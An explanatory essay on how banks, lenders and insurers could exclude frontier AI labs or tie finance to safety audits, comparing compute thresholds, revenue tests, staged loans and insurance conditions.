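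### What an exclusion policy for AI would have to define

A bank that wanted to exclude AI companies would first have to decide which companies count. Banks usually identify coal companies by the share of their revenue that comes from coal. A similar test for AI would include OpenAI but not Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

A limit on the amount of computing used to train a model would work better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later cancelled, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Labs do not always publish these figures, so a bank would need to demand them. The limit would also become outdated as better methods let labs build equally capable models with less computing.

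Insurers have shown what happens when the definition is too wide. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would cover almost any modern business. Bloomberg Law notes that the insurance market has no standard definition of AI. Here is how three possible rules would treat four borrowers:

| Borrower | Over half of revenue from AI models | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any use of AI |
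|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Google | Lend | Probably refuse | Refuse |
| Developer renting a data centre to OpenAI | Lend | Lend | Refuse |
| Hospital with an AI chatbot | Lend | Lend | Refuse |

The policy would also have to specify which activity it restricts. Coal policies often distinguish expansion from existing mines, and the closest equivalent for AI is the distinction between training a more capable model and running an existing one. But the same chips can do both, and a lab can spend a general loan on either. A rule against financing new training runs would therefore have the same weakness as a ban on project finance for coal mines, unless it covered the whole lab and the developers that rent to the lab.

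A policy would also need a rule for ending the exclusion. Coal policies rarely need one, because a bank that excludes a coal company expects it to close or sell its mines. Few critics want AI labs to close for good, so a bank might lend again once the lab had passed an outside test or a safety law was in force. If the bank waited for every leading lab to agree to a pause, one Chinese company could keep the exclusion in place indefinitely by refusing.

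Finally, someone would have to maintain an equivalent of Urgewald's Global Coal Exit List, covering the labs, their largest models and the data centres they rent. There are far fewer leading labs than coal companies, so the list would take less work, provided the labs disclosed enough.

### Conditions in loans and insurance

A lender can also agree to serve a lab and attach conditions. Amazon already does this for a commercial purpose. It has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a certain amount of computing capacity. A bank could use the same structure for safety:

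1. The loan contract names an outside auditor and gives it access to the lab's models and test results.
2. The lender pays out the first part of the loan.
3. Before each later part, the auditor reports whether the lab has kept to an agreed set of safety rules.
4. If it has not, the lender withholds the money until the lab corrects the problem.
5. Once the lender has paid out everything, a failed audit raises the interest rate or lets the lender demand repayment.

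This has several advantages over refusing the loan. The lender keeps influence that it would lose by refusing. The lab can comply without falling behind its rivals. A bank could also defend an audit as a judgement about financial risk, since a lab whose models break into other companies' systems may face large claims. That would make the audit harder to attack as debanking.

The labs may resist audits less than a halt. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. It did delay training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

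But a lender can impose only conditions that cost the borrower less than switching to another lender. Suppose a bank offers a developer $5 billion at 6% if the lab renting the building accepts a yearly audit, and a private credit fund offers the same sum at 6.2% with no conditions. The bank's loan saves $10 million a year. The developer and the lab would accept an audit that costs them $3 million, but not a requirement to delay a new model that might bring in billions. Labs that pay for everything from profits would not face lenders' conditions.

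Insurers have more experience of tying their business to safety standards. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of local building law. Some insurers now test AI systems before covering them. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the client, pays if the system does worse, and sells up to $50 million of this cover. The biggest labs have little need for a policy that small, but they may buy one to show regulators and investors that an outsider has examined their models.

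Insurance for executives may be a stronger source of pressure. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover directors if the company had reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. Directors would then risk their own money, which could make them more careful but also less willing to record safety problems.

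Cyber insurance is a reason for caution about relying on insurers to check AI labs. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, did little to check their clients' security, and may have encouraged ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. AI insurers face the same temptation to skip checks and know even less about what they cover. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers unable to judge the most capable models. An audit condition would therefore do little unless the lab gave the auditor access that insurers do not have now.
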